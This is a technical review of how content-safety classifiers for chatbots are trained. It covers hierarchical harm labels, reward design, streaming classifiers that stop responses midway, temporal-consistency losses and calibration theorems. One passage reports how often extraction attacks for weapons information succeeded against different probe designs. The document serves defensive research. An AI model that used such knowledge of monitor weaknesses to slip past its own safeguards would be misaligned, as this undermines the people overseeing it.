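*Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes Hi-Guard, a system with a hierarchy built into its training. Hi-Guard moderates posts with text and images on the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. A small model first filters out posts that look safe. A larger model reads the category definitions, writes an explanation and then names a complete path through four levels, such as "Minor → Inappropriate Behavior Involving Minors → Delinquent Social Atmosphere → Underage Drinking".

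The path includes every parent of the final category, so a valid answer can't contain the child without the parent. But each post gets only one path, so if a post shows underage drinking and also insults an ethnic group, the model has to leave one of them out.

The developers trained the larger model by reinforcement learning. At each level l, from 1 to 4, choosing the correct category gives a reward of 1, choosing one of its siblings gives −2^(l−1), and any other answer gives 0. The accuracy reward is the average over the four levels. The table shows the possible rewards for a post about underage drinking, excluding a separate point for correct formatting.

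| Answer | Rewards by level | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct path | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong only at level 4 | 1, 1, 1, −8 | −1.25 |
| Wrong from level 3 | 1, 1, −4, 0 | −0.50 |
| Wrong from level 2 | 1, −2, 0, 0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong from level 1 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25 |
| "No Risk" | set separately | −1.25 |

The reward therefore penalizes choosing a sibling of the correct category more than choosing a distant one. Most hierarchical losses do the opposite and penalize an error less the closer it is to the correct category. Li, Jin and colleagues chose their reward because models confuse siblings most often. But it also gives choosing a sibling the same reward as missing the risk completely, although an operator would usually treat underage smoking and underage drinking similarly.

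The reward can favour worse answers. The training program generates four answers for each post and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If three answers are wrong only at level 4 and one is wrong from level 1, the average reward is −1.00. The answer that is wrong from level 1 scores above that average, so training makes it more likely. This should be rare if, as the developers say, nearly all mistakes are between close categories.

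The researchers tested the system by adding one component at a time. The next table shows the version with both models. "Known" categories appeared in the training data, and "new" ones did not.

| Version | Precision, known | Recall, known | Precision, new | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, flat labels | 52.6% | 73.4% | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| + written definitions | 55.9% | 78.7% | 44.1% | 54.7% |
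| + four-level paths | 60.5% | 77.8% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| + reward for each level | 59.3% | 80.5% | 52.7% | 59.4% |

The paths raised precision, especially on new categories, but slightly lowered recall. The graded reward then raised recall and slightly lowered precision. Tests with the larger model alone showed the same pattern. These results are the best direct evidence that a hierarchy can help a safety classifier during training. However, they don't isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because the version with paths also gave the model definitions of the parent and sibling categories, and some of the gain may come from that extra text.

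Overall accuracy on known categories rose from 83.3% to 86.5% across the four versions. Four-fifths of the test posts were safe, so always answering "No Risk" would have reached 80%.

### Hierarchies in other guard models

Few guard models from 2026 seem to use a hierarchy in their training loss or reward, although many have detailed categories. *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026), from Ant Group, has a taxonomy with three levels and more than 80 narrow types of risk. Its reward gives 0.8 for the correct safe-or-unsafe verdict and 0.2 for the exact category. The model therefore earns 0.8 for putting an unsafe post in the wrong category, however close that category is to the right one, and nothing for calling the post safe. The reward gives priority to the overall verdict, but no part of it links a child category to its parent.

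*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, uses 2,940 subcategories to plan its training data. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generate harmful prompts and harmless ones with similar vocabulary. The finished model outputs one or more of 75 labels rather than scoring the subcategories. Each label combines a verdict with a broader category, so a single label can't contradict itself.

Wang and colleagues built SafeAtlas Guard with ordered thresholds, which makes it closer to hierarchy training. Its ordinal loss compares the model's probability of exceeding each severity level with a target. The targets are slightly blurred, so the target for a level 3 text also gives some probability to levels 2 and 4. In their comparisons, most of the improvement came from replacing two labels with five. The ordinal loss, which enforces the order of the labels, added a smaller improvement at all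 three model sizes.

### Do real labels obey the rules?

R²-Guard's 17 indirect rules show how easy it is to include doubtful rules in a system. Judging by the category names, eight of them link a narrower category to a broader one, as in "threatening hate implies hate". The other nine are usually true at best. One treats profanity as implying insult, but people also swear in delight. Another treats criminal planning as implying violence, which is false for tax fraud. A third treats self-harm intent and self-harm instructions as mutually exclusive, but one message can contain both. R²-Guard's overall verdict may still be right despite such mistakes, because each of these categories already implies "unsafe". The mistakes would matter more in a system that reported the category scores.

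Labels can violate a rule even when the rule is true by definition. In a study at Cisco, Berlin and Swanda (2026, *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*) gave four annotators a detailed definition of non-violent crime that explicitly included piracy. On about 100 prompts similar to one asking how to download a copyrighted film for free, only one of the four chose "non-violent crime". If "piracy" were a separate child category, these labels would violate the rule that piracy is a non-violent crime, even though the rule is correct.

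Annotators also treated overlapping categories as mutually exclusive. They labeled some texts as financial harm but not as non-violent crime, although both applied. A developer who extracts rules from such data could wrongly conclude that the categories never overlap. In C-HMCNN, a missing parent label can also cause the loss to lower a correct child score.

Definitions differ between organisations, too. OpenAI's threatening harassment category covers threats towards any target. Cisco's definition of harassment requires an identifiable real target, so a bomb threat against nobody in particular doesn't count. The rule "a threat is harassment" is therefore much more reliable under OpenAI's policy than under Cisco's. If a system combines several providers' categories, as R²-Guard does, its developers need to check each rule against each provider's definitions.

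Berlin and Swanda state as background, without measuring it, that small differences in definition can change the share of flagged texts tenfold. They did measure how often definitions disagree, by having GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, once under each of several definitions. Pairs of definitions gave different labels in 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations for non-violent crime, compared with 3 to 20 for hate speech. A rule about hate speech is therefore more likely to hold if the definition changes than one about non-violent crime.

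More detailed definitions reduced disagreement between models. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassment intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 cases with a one-paragraph definition, and in 0.4 of every 1,000 with Cisco's full definition of more than 300 lines. Two models can share a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy. But the researchers used each disagreement to find and rewrite an unclear passage in the policy. If they had simply trained the models to agree, those passages would have stayed unclear.

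### Severity and intent

Ordered severity levels may not measure severity, even though they seem to offer a rule with no exceptions. Wang and colleagues assign requests and responses to five levels using the votes of three guards. The top level means that all three voted "unsafe", and the middle levels mean that they disagreed. A mild but obvious breach can therefore rank above a dangerous request that the guards disagree on.

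Human judgments supported the order only loosely. When two items were one level apart, annotators agreed with the order in 61.8% of pairs, reversed it in 15.8% and saw no difference in the rest. With a gap of two or more levels, they agreed in 80.2% and reversed it in 5.8%. An ordinal layer would enforce the order on every pair, including those the annotators reversed.

Berlin and Swanda's other change was to separate intent from content. For each category, one label records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and another records whether harmful material appeared in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, the intent label is "yes" and the content label is "no". If a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse from it, the intent label is "no" and the content label is "yes".

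The distinction helps explain why "self-harm intent implies self-harm" is a doubtful rule. It links a category about what the user wants to one about what the text contains. Separate hierarchies for intent and content avoid this problem and let an operator alert a support team to the user's intent without blocking a harmless reply.

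## What should consistency mean while a response is still being written?

Chatbots usually display a response while generating it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A classifier that waits for the complete text may flag harmful content only after the user has read it. A streaming classifier instead classifies every prefix, the part of the response generated so far, so the system can stop a harmful response midway.

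Scoring each prefix as if it were a complete response works badly. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete responses. Compared with scoring only the complete text, scoring every prefix raised the share of harmful responses caught from 92% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmless responses let through from 93% to 63%. Part of that drop is probably due to the number of prefixes, because a classifier that scores hundreds of them has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. Some developers therefore add training terms that relate each score to the next, and the right relation depends on what the score means.

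### Harm so far, or harm in the end

A score for a prefix can mean two things. A harm-so-far score is the probability that the text already written contains harm. A forecast is the probability that the finished response will be harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which might continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. These words contain no harm, so their harm-so-far score should be close to 0. If a third of the responses that begin this way give a dangerous procedure, the forecast should be about 0.33.

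Each meaning has its own consistency rule. Harm that the user has already read can't be undone, so a harm-so-far score should never fall:

p_{t+1} ≥ p_t for every possible next token

Here p_t is the score after t tokens. The rule assumes that whether a prefix is harmful depends only on the prefix. If a classifier gives an ambiguous sentence an intermediate score and the next sentence shows that the text is a cake recipe, lowering the score is a sensible correction.

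A forecast can fall, for example when a response that might have contained instructions turns into a refusal. But it shouldn't rise or fall predictably. If a classifier could expect its score to rise, it would already have reason to give a higher one. The current forecast should therefore equal the average of the next one:

p_t = Σ (over possible next tokens) P(token) × p_{t+1}

Suppose the forecast is 0.3 and there are two equally likely next tokens. If one raises the forecast to 0.5, the other must lower it to 0.1.

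A score that obeys both rules can never change. Under the harm-so-far rule, the change in score from one prefix to the next is zero or positive for every possible next token. Under the forecast rule, the average change over those tokens is zero. Numbers that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. The score therefore keeps the value it had before the first token, so it can depend only on the prompt. It gives a refusal the same score as a set of instructions written in response to the same prompt.

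Lenin and colleagues' first model came close to this. In its training data, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the model could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. When the researchers tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

A designer has to choose whether the score for an unfinished response means "harm so far" or "harm in the end", or train a separate head for each. A response that already contains harm will still be harmful when it is finished, so with two heads, "harm so far" is the child category and "harm in the end" is the parent. The "harm so far" score should never exceed the "harm in the end" score.

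The choice also affects when a threshold stops a response. A system that uses a harm-so-far score stops a response once harm has begun, while one that uses a forecast can stop it earlier but will also interrupt some responses that would have stayed harmless. If the forecast is accurate, at least half of the responses it stops at a threshold of 0.5 would have ended in harm. So if 1% of all responses are harmful, an accurate forecast can reach 0.5 in at most 2% of responses, which operators can check.

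Another disadvantage of forecasts is that they depend on the chatbot, while a harm-so-far score depends only on the prompt and the text written so far. The same opening might lead to harm 1% of the time with one chatbot and 30% of the time with another, so a developer who replaces the chatbot has to check the forecasts again.

### Writing rules about time

Temporal logic adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for finite traces (sequences that end). In this logic, the harm-so-far rule is "always, if the text is harmful now, it is harmful at the next step".

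The last step has no next step, so the logic has two versions of "next". "Weak next" counts as true at the last step, and "strong next" counts as false. With strong next, a response that is harmful at its last token breaks the rule. The last token must therefore be harmless, which means the one before it must be too, and so on back to the start. Only a response with no harm at all could satisfy the rule, so a loss based on it would train the classifier never to report harm.

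Chevallier and colleagues guard against such mistakes by defining the logic in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They prove that their differentiable loss agrees with the logic, then generate the training code automatically from the checked definitions. In their experiments, they trained a network to plan paths through a space, so the results don't show how well the method works on text.

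For the harm-so-far rule alone, a developer can apply the hinge penalty to each pair of neighbouring scores:

L = Σ (t = 2 to T) max(0, p_{t−1} − p_t) / (T − 1)

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a streaming classifier with a penalty for falls in its score from one token to the next, averaged over all the steps between tokens. If the scores for four tokens are 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, the only fall is 0.3 and there are three steps, so the loss is 0.3/3 = 0.1. Like any constraint loss, this penalty only supplements the labels.

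Developers can also guarantee the rule by reporting the highest score so far, just as a constraint layer raises a parent's score to that of its highest-scoring child. Lenin and colleagues similarly keep the verdict at "unsafe" once the classifier has raised an alarm. False alarms accumulate here too, because one mistaken spike in the score can mark the whole response as unsafe. Lenin and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring either one score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive scores of at least 0.70 before raising an alarm.

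### Learning a forecast from later scores

Training the classifier to predict the final label from every prefix already produces a forecast. If 30% of the responses that begin with a certain prefix end in harm, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when that prefix scores 0.3. But the label is a noisy target for an early prefix, because it also depends on everything the chatbot writes afterwards.

Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, propose a less noisy target. Their loss trains the score for the complete text towards the label, and it trains each earlier score towards the model's own score for the next prefix. For two classes it is

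L = H(y, p_T) + Σ (t < T) H(p′_{t+1}, p_t)

where H(q, p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) is the cross-entropy, y is the label, and p′ is a score from an earlier copy of the model, which stays fixed during the update.

Suppose a prefix scores 0.3, the next prefix scores 0.6, and the response ends in harm. Ordinary training pushes the first prefix's raw output up by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while the temporal-consistency loss pushes it up by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If the next prefix scored 0.1 instead, the temporal-consistency loss would push the first score down, even though the response ends in harm.

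The label at the end is still essential, because a constant score of 0.5 would also obey the forecast rule.

A setting called λ blends the two kinds of target. The target is the next score when λ = 0, the final label when λ = 1, and a weighted average of all later scores and the label when λ is in between. For example, if λ = 0.5 and a prefix two tokens from the end has later scores of 0.6 and 0.8 and a label of 1, its target is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75.

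Temporal-consistency training can learn from less data because it pools information across texts. Maystre and colleagues show this with an artificial process of several stages, each with W possible states. Each state is equally likely to lead to any state in the next stage, and a coin flip at the end decides the class. With 20 states per stage and 400 sequences, about 20 sequences start in any given state. Ordinary training estimates that state's class probability from those 20 sequences alone, while temporal-consistency training also uses data from all 400 sequences about later states. With enough data, its average squared error for a starting state is 1/W of ordinary training's, or one-twentieth in this example. Real texts rarely pass through identical states, and the researchers note that their theory doesn't strictly apply to language models.

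They then fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on film reviews (IMDB) and three sets of texts sorted by topic. The table shows the percentage of texts that each method classified correctly after 4 tokens, after 16 tokens and at the end.

| Dataset | 4 tokens, ordinary | 4 tokens, consistent | 16 tokens, ordinary | 16 tokens, consistent | Full text, ordinary | Full text, consistent |
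|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED | 30.5 | 33.7 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Newsgroups | 27.7 | 33.4 | 40.1 | 44.7 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| IMDB | 63.5 | 64.7 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| AG News | 80.0 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

The gains were largest on short prefixes. On OHSUMED, a model trained the ordinary way had to be about ten times larger to match one trained with the temporal-consistency loss. Successive predictions also changed less, though the forecast rule isn't meant to keep changes small. A good forecast should change sharply when decisive evidence arrives, as long as its changes average to zero.

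The experiment closest to moderation used school mathematics problems. A small classifier read a language model's solution token by token and forecast whether the final answer would be correct. After eight tokens, it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time. Using its forecasts to abandon unpromising solutions after ten tokens reduced the number of generated tokens by 23–33% at the same accuracy. Stopping a response that is likely to become harmful is a similar task, but none of these experiments used harmful text.

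### Linking tokens to the whole response

The Streaming Content Monitor, Li, Sheng and colleagues' own classifier, uses a logical rule that relates the parts of a response to the whole. One head scores every token. During training, a second head scores the complete response, and the developers discard this head afterwards. In use, the monitor stops the response once it has flagged k tokens. The developers choose k, from 1 to 10, using validation data.

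The token scores do not exactly match either meaning. To create token labels, Li, Sheng and colleagues had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and all other words as harmless. So a correct score should drop at every "the" or "of" in a harmful sentence. But the number of flagged tokens never falls, so the verdict behaves like a harm-so-far verdict. The researchers also want the monitor to anticipate what comes next. In one example, it responds to the word "However" between a warning about poaching and a guide to doing it.

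They describe the rule in two directions. If the response is harmful, at least one token should be harmful, and if the response is harmless, every token should be harmless. The formula they print covers only the first direction. With c as the score for the whole response and m as the highest token score, it is

L = −ln(1 − c + cm)

The product loss for "harmful response implies harmful token" is −ln 0.44 = 0.82 when the response scores 0.8 and the highest token 0.3. If the response scores 0.3 and the highest token 0.8, the loss is only −ln 0.94 = 0.06, although the second direction, "harmful token implies harmful response", forbids a high token score in an apparently harmless response. Minimizing the loss raises the token score in both cases, so only the labels can lower it.

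The table compares the monitor with and without this loss. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. All figures are percentages, and precision and recall are for harmful responses.

| Model size (parameters) | Macro F1, without | Macro F1, with | Precision, without | Precision, with | Recall, without | Recall, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 94.78 | 95.64 | 98.46 | 95.09 | 89.87 | 95.17 |
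| 1.5 billion | 92.53 | 97.91 | 91.79 | 97.37 | 91.50 | 97.97 |
| 7 billion | 96.13 | 97.45 | 99.00 | 97.12 | 92.36 | 97.19 |

Recall rose by about five or six points at every size, while precision fell at two of the three. A loss that only raises token scores would produce this pattern. Lowering k also trades precision for recall, but the researchers chose k for the best F1, so a different k probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The large improvement at 1.5 billion parameters is harder to interpret because, without the loss, that model did worse than the one a third of its size, which suggests its training may have gone poorly for other reasons.

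### Anchoring the beginning and the end

Token labels are expensive, so most datasets have one label per response. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, describe a streaming classifier from Alibaba that trains on such labels. It reads the internal activations of the chatbot's language model and updates a small memory after each token. The loss has three parts:

- Anchors train the first ten tokens towards "harmless" and the last ten towards the response's label.
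- A total-variation term penalises every change in the score, up or down.
- A monotonicity term, according to the text, penalises falls in the harm score.

Together these terms favour a score that starts low and, if the response is harmful, rises once and stays high. They do little to determine when it rises, so the timing has to come from the evidence in the text. A score that rises once from 0.1 to 0.9 has a total variation of 0.8 whether the rise happens at the eleventh token or the hundredth, while a score that goes from 0.1 to 0.9, back to 0.2 and up to 0.9 again has a total variation of 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.2.

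The printed formula for the monotonicity term, the average of max(0, p_t − p_{t−1}), seems to have the wrong sign because it penalises rises in p. It would match the text if p were the "harmless" score, but the paper doesn't say so.

This error would matter less than it appears to. The total of all the rises in a response minus the total of all the falls equals the last score minus the first. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 have rises totaling 1.0 and a fall of 0.3, and the difference is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The printed penalty therefore equals the intended one plus (p_T − p_1)/(T − 1). Both versions push every score between the first and last in the same way. The printed version also pushes the last score down and the first one up, but only weakly in a long response, and the anchors there can counteract it.

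Li, Wu and colleagues tested the loss and the memory separately, starting from a simple head that reads only the current token's activations. In the table, "last token" is the F1 score when the final score decides the verdict, and "any token" is the F1 score when one flagged token is enough to flag the whole response, as in real use.

| Version | WildGuard, last token | WildGuard, any token | S-Eval, last token | S-Eval, any token |
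|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple head | 0.241 | 0.498 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| Simple head, anchored loss | 0.667 | 0.412 | 0.885 | 0.853 |
| Head with memory | 0.843 | 0.509 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| Head with memory, anchored loss | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.925 |

On WildGuard, adding the loss to the simple head made streaming detection worse. With the memory, the same loss raised it from 0.509 to 0.833, possibly because a score can stay high after a harmful passage only if the classifier keeps track of that passage. On S-Eval, the loss improved detection with both heads, but by only 0.024 with the memory. The experiment used all three parts of the loss together, so it doesn't show which part helped.

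The gain may also depend on the underlying model. Wei and colleagues retrained Kelp on a version of the same language model that had no instruction training. Kelp's streaming F1 was then 0.601 on this benchmark's WildGuard responses and 0.883 on its S-Eval responses.

The anchors assume that every response begins harmlessly. In Lenin and colleagues' first training set, only 2.2% of unsafe responses began that way. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Lenin and colleagues can count an opening such as "Sure. Step 1" as harmful if the request was harmful. The assumption fails more clearly for very short answers. If a harmful answer is ten tokens long, the two anchors cover almost the same tokens but train the classifier towards opposite labels, so the loss is lowest when the classifier's output is near 0.5.

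Lenin and colleagues avoid the assumption by labelling where the harm begins. They treat tokens before that point as safe and all later ones as unsafe, and weight tokens within 16 positions of the transition up to five times as heavily in the loss. To correct the model that judged only prompts, they wrote 106,043 more responses, pairing each safe one with an unsafe answer to the same prompt. About half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. They trained a copy of the model on these responses and averaged its weights with the original's. Macro F1 over six benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false positives fell by 38%.

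### Harmful and harmless responses that begin the same way

The choice between the two meanings matters most when a prefix could lead to either a harmless or a harmful exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), which describes the classifiers Anthropic uses to protect its Claude models, discusses this case. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening, but one later becomes harmful. Training every prefix towards its exchange's label pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. The researchers regard this as a mistake because the opening itself is harmless.

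Their classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the language model's activations. They change its training in two ways. They average its raw outputs over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single spike has less effect. They then weight the loss at each position t according to the smoothed output z_t:

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ (over all positions s) exp(z_s/τ)

The temperature τ is 1 in their experiments. Positions that already look harmful get most of the weight, and those that look harmless get almost none.

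Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one each have two positions, a shared opening and a continuation. The opening has a raw output of −3, which is a score of 0.05. In the harmful exchange, the continuation has an output of 2, so the opening gets only 0.7% of the weight. In the harmless exchange, the continuation also has an output of −3, so the opening gets 50%. If we treat the weights as fixed, the harmful exchange pushes the opening's output up by 0.006 and the harmless one pushes it down by 0.024, so the opening's score stays low. With equal weights, the upward push would be 0.48 and the downward push still 0.024, so the score would climb towards 0.5.

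The weighting also penalises false alarms heavily. In a harmless exchange, it gives the most weight to the highest-scoring position, which is the one most likely to stop the response by mistake.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Attacks succeeded most often against the probe with neither change, less often with either one, and least often with both. The experiment supports using the loss to train a filter, but it doesn't show that the score for a prefix is an accurate probability.

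If half of the exchanges with a given opening become harmful, a calibrated forecast for that opening is 0.5, and a score of 0.05 is badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues' argument therefore assumes that the score should measure harm so far. They do have a practical point, because harmful exchanges are usually far more common in training data than in real use. If only one exchange in 1,000 with this opening becomes harmful in real use, the correct forecast is 0.001. A developer who wants a forecast could train on data with realistic proportions or adjust the scores afterwards. The softmax-weighted loss keeps the score low without estimating the proportion.

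### Comparing the losses on the same model

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, compares several of these losses using the same language model, classifier architecture and training data. It measures the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. The items are individual tokens at the token level and whole responses at the response level, where each response takes the score of its highest-scoring token. The figures are averages over three test sets.

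| Training loss | Response level | Token level |
|---|---|---|
| Response label at every token | 0.9739 | 0.9228 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.9875 | 0.9478 |
| Kelp | 0.9912 | 0.9193 |
| SingProbe | 0.9887 | 0.9481 |

Kelp's loss was best at recognising harmful responses and worst at locating the harm. This fits its formula, which has little influence on when the score rises. But the comparison used SingProbe's architecture instead of Kelp's recurrent memory, and the WildGuard results suggest the loss may depend on that memory.

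SingProbe's own loss is a variant of the softmax weighting. It starts with nearly equal weights and emphasises high-scoring tokens only once the scores have begun to differ. The Ant Group team added this step because an untrained classifier's highest scores are mostly noise. This loss gives almost the same results as the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss.

The token-level measure favours scores that measure harm so far, because every token in a safe opening is labelled harmless. A perfect forecast of whether the full response will be harmful would lose points for rising before the harm began. Training every token towards the response label produces this kind of forecast, so its lower token-level result is partly due to the labels.

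Wei and colleagues use the classifier's own scores to estimate where harm begins. In the first round of training, every token in a harmful response has the target 1. Before each later round, they add up the rises in the previous round's scores, ignoring the falls, and rescale the running total so that it ends at 1. If the scores were 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the rises are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and the rescaled totals are 0, 0.17, 0.83, 0.83 and 1. The targets move gradually from 1 to these totals, which never fall from one token to the next.

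On S-Eval, these targets raised streaming F1 from 87.5% to 93.6%. Then adding the monotonicity penalty changed it by only 0.01 points, presumably because the targets had already taught the classifier not to lower its score. In a separate comparison, training with the label at every token led to 137 false alarms and 10 missed responses, while the refined targets led to 38 false alarms and 31 misses. Both classifiers used a threshold of 0.5, which isn't quite fair because a forecast and a harm-so-far score mean different things at 0.5. A higher threshold would have reduced the forecast's false alarms. The test also counts only whether an alarm occurred, so it can't confirm that the estimated starting points are right.

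### When is an early alarm a mistake?

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared where classifiers raised an alarm with where human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream, another streaming classifier, tended to raise the alarm before the marked token. Fang and colleagues conclude that these classifiers react to isolated keywords. Their own method, which selects features of an existing classifier's activations without further training, matched the annotators more closely.

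Early alarms are mistakes if the score should measure harm so far. But all 300 responses became harmful, so every early alarm was also a correct forecast. To tell good forecasting from a reaction to keywords, researchers also need responses that begin the same way and stay harmless. SingStreamBench, the test set that accompanies SingProbe, includes such cases. Its developers made them by having a language model safely continue openings that had led to harm. But they chose the mix of safe and unsafe continuations, so it doesn't reflect how often a chatbot would produce each.

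Qwen3Guard-Stream's early alarms may reflect its training labels. As Lenin and colleagues explain, its developers sampled continuations from every prefix and looked for the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe. A language model then had to confirm the choice. This method defines the start of harm partly by what is likely to follow, so the labeled start can come before the first harmful word. The same sampling could test a forecast of harm. If the forecast is well calibrated, about 60% of the continuations from prefixes scored 0.6 should be harmful. The Ant Group team chose not to create training labels this way because generating and judging several continuations for every prefix takes a lot of computation.

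## Does enforcing consistency improve calibration?

Category scores are useful for setting thresholds or choosing texts for human review only if they match how often texts actually belong to each category. Coherence doesn't guarantee this calibration. For example, a classifier might give each of 100 texts a score of 0.6 for self-harm instructions and 0.8 for the parent category, self-harm. These scores are coherent because the child category never scores above its parent. But if only 10 of the texts contain instructions and 30 are self-harm content, both scores are 50 percentage points too high.

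Calibrated heads can also be incoherent. Suppose 40 of 100 texts are self-harm content, and 20 of those 40 contain instructions. The child head, which detects instructions, gives every text 0.2. The parent head, which detects self-harm content, gives 0.1 to 50 texts, of which 5 are self-harm content, and 0.7 to the other 50, of which 35 are. Both heads are perfectly calibrated, but the child's score is higher than the parent's on the first 50 texts. At most 5 of those texts can contain instructions, so 0.2 is too high for them, although it is right on average over all 100.

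### What the coherence theorem guarantees

For any set of incoherent scores, some coherent set would do better whatever the correct labels are. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed this for the Brier score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved it for every continuous proper scoring rule in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*.

A scoring rule sets the penalty for a probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.60 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, exaggerating from 0.60 to 0.65 would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. Cross-entropy is also proper, so the theorem covers the usual training loss as well as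 the Brier score.

By the theorem, any incoherent set of scores can be replaced by a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every case the rules allow, while a coherent set has no such replacement. The table shows the summed Brier scores for the running example (child 0.7, parent 0.4) before and after each of the four repairs described earlier.

| Repair | Child, parent | Neither label holds | Both hold | Only the parent holds |
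|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.850 |
| Nearest coherent point | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 | 0.505 |
| Raise the parent | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.980 | 0.180 | 0.580 |
| Lower the child | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.720 | 0.520 |
| Condition on the rule | 0.48, 0.69 | 0.709 | 0.364 | 0.329 |

Only moving to the nearest coherent point lowers the penalty in all three cases. Whether each of the other moves lowers it depends on which labels are correct.

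In the geometric proof, the two scores are the coordinates of a point in a square, with the child's score on one axis and the parent's on the other. The three permitted outcomes are corners of the square, and the coherent scores fill the triangle between them. The summed Brier score is the squared distance from the point to the correct corner. When a point outside the triangle moves to the nearest point of the triangle, it gets closer to all three corners. The summed Brier score falls by at least the squared length of the move, which here is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

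*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses distances of this kind to measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is. For one parent and one child, the guaranteed improvement is half the square of the hinge penalty. If the child scores 0.01 above its parent, the guaranteed improvement is 0.00005, which an operator can ignore.

The nearest point depends on the scoring rule. With cross-entropy, both scores in the running example become 0.555, almost the same as with the Brier score. But scores of 0.90 and 0.05 both become 0.475 with the Brier score and 0.41 with cross-entropy. Predd and colleagues allow a different rule for each event, so the theorem also covers the weighted version of this repair, as long as the penalty uses the same weights.

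### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only the total penalty, so an individual head's penalty can rise. If neither label holds in the running example, the child's penalty falls from 0.49 to 0.30 but the parent's rises from 0.16 to 0.30, which hurts an operator who uses only the parent's score. The repair also adds a false alarm in this case. At a threshold of 0.5, the original scores produce one, from the child, and the repaired scores produce one from each head.

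It also assumes that the rule has no exceptions. If a text really belongs to the child category but not the parent, as might happen with "self-harm intent", the repair raises the penalty from 0.25 to 0.505.

A better Brier score also doesn't imply better calibration. In the earlier example with two calibrated heads, the repair moves both scores to 0.15 on the 50 texts where they conflict. This improves the Brier score on each of them, but leaves neither head calibrated. Only 10% of these texts are self-harm content, so the parent's original score of 0.1 was exactly right and 0.15 is too high. Raising it to 0.2 would have doubled the correct score. The child's head now gives 0.15 to a group in which at most 10% of texts contain instructions, and 0.2 to a group in which at least 30% do.

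Finally, the theorem applies to scores that already exist, whereas a constraint loss changes the network that produces them. Training can make scores coherent in many ways, and the theorem doesn't rank them. For example, scores of zero for every text are coherent, and no other scores are more accurate in every case, because zeros are perfect whenever the text is harmless.

### How semantic loss creates overconfidence

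Some constraint losses damage calibration. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with independent outputs minimises the semantic loss only if it is completely certain about some of them and those outputs alone guarantee that the rule holds.

The paper's example is a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. The loss is −ln(1 − r × g), where r and g are the network's probabilities for red and green. It is zero only if the network gives red or green a probability of zero, so the network can't represent uncertainty about which light is on and also bring the loss to zero.

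The rule "child implies parent" has the same problem. Scores of 0.5 for both child and parent are coherent, but semantic loss still pushes them towards 0 or 1, while the hinge penalty leaves them unchanged.

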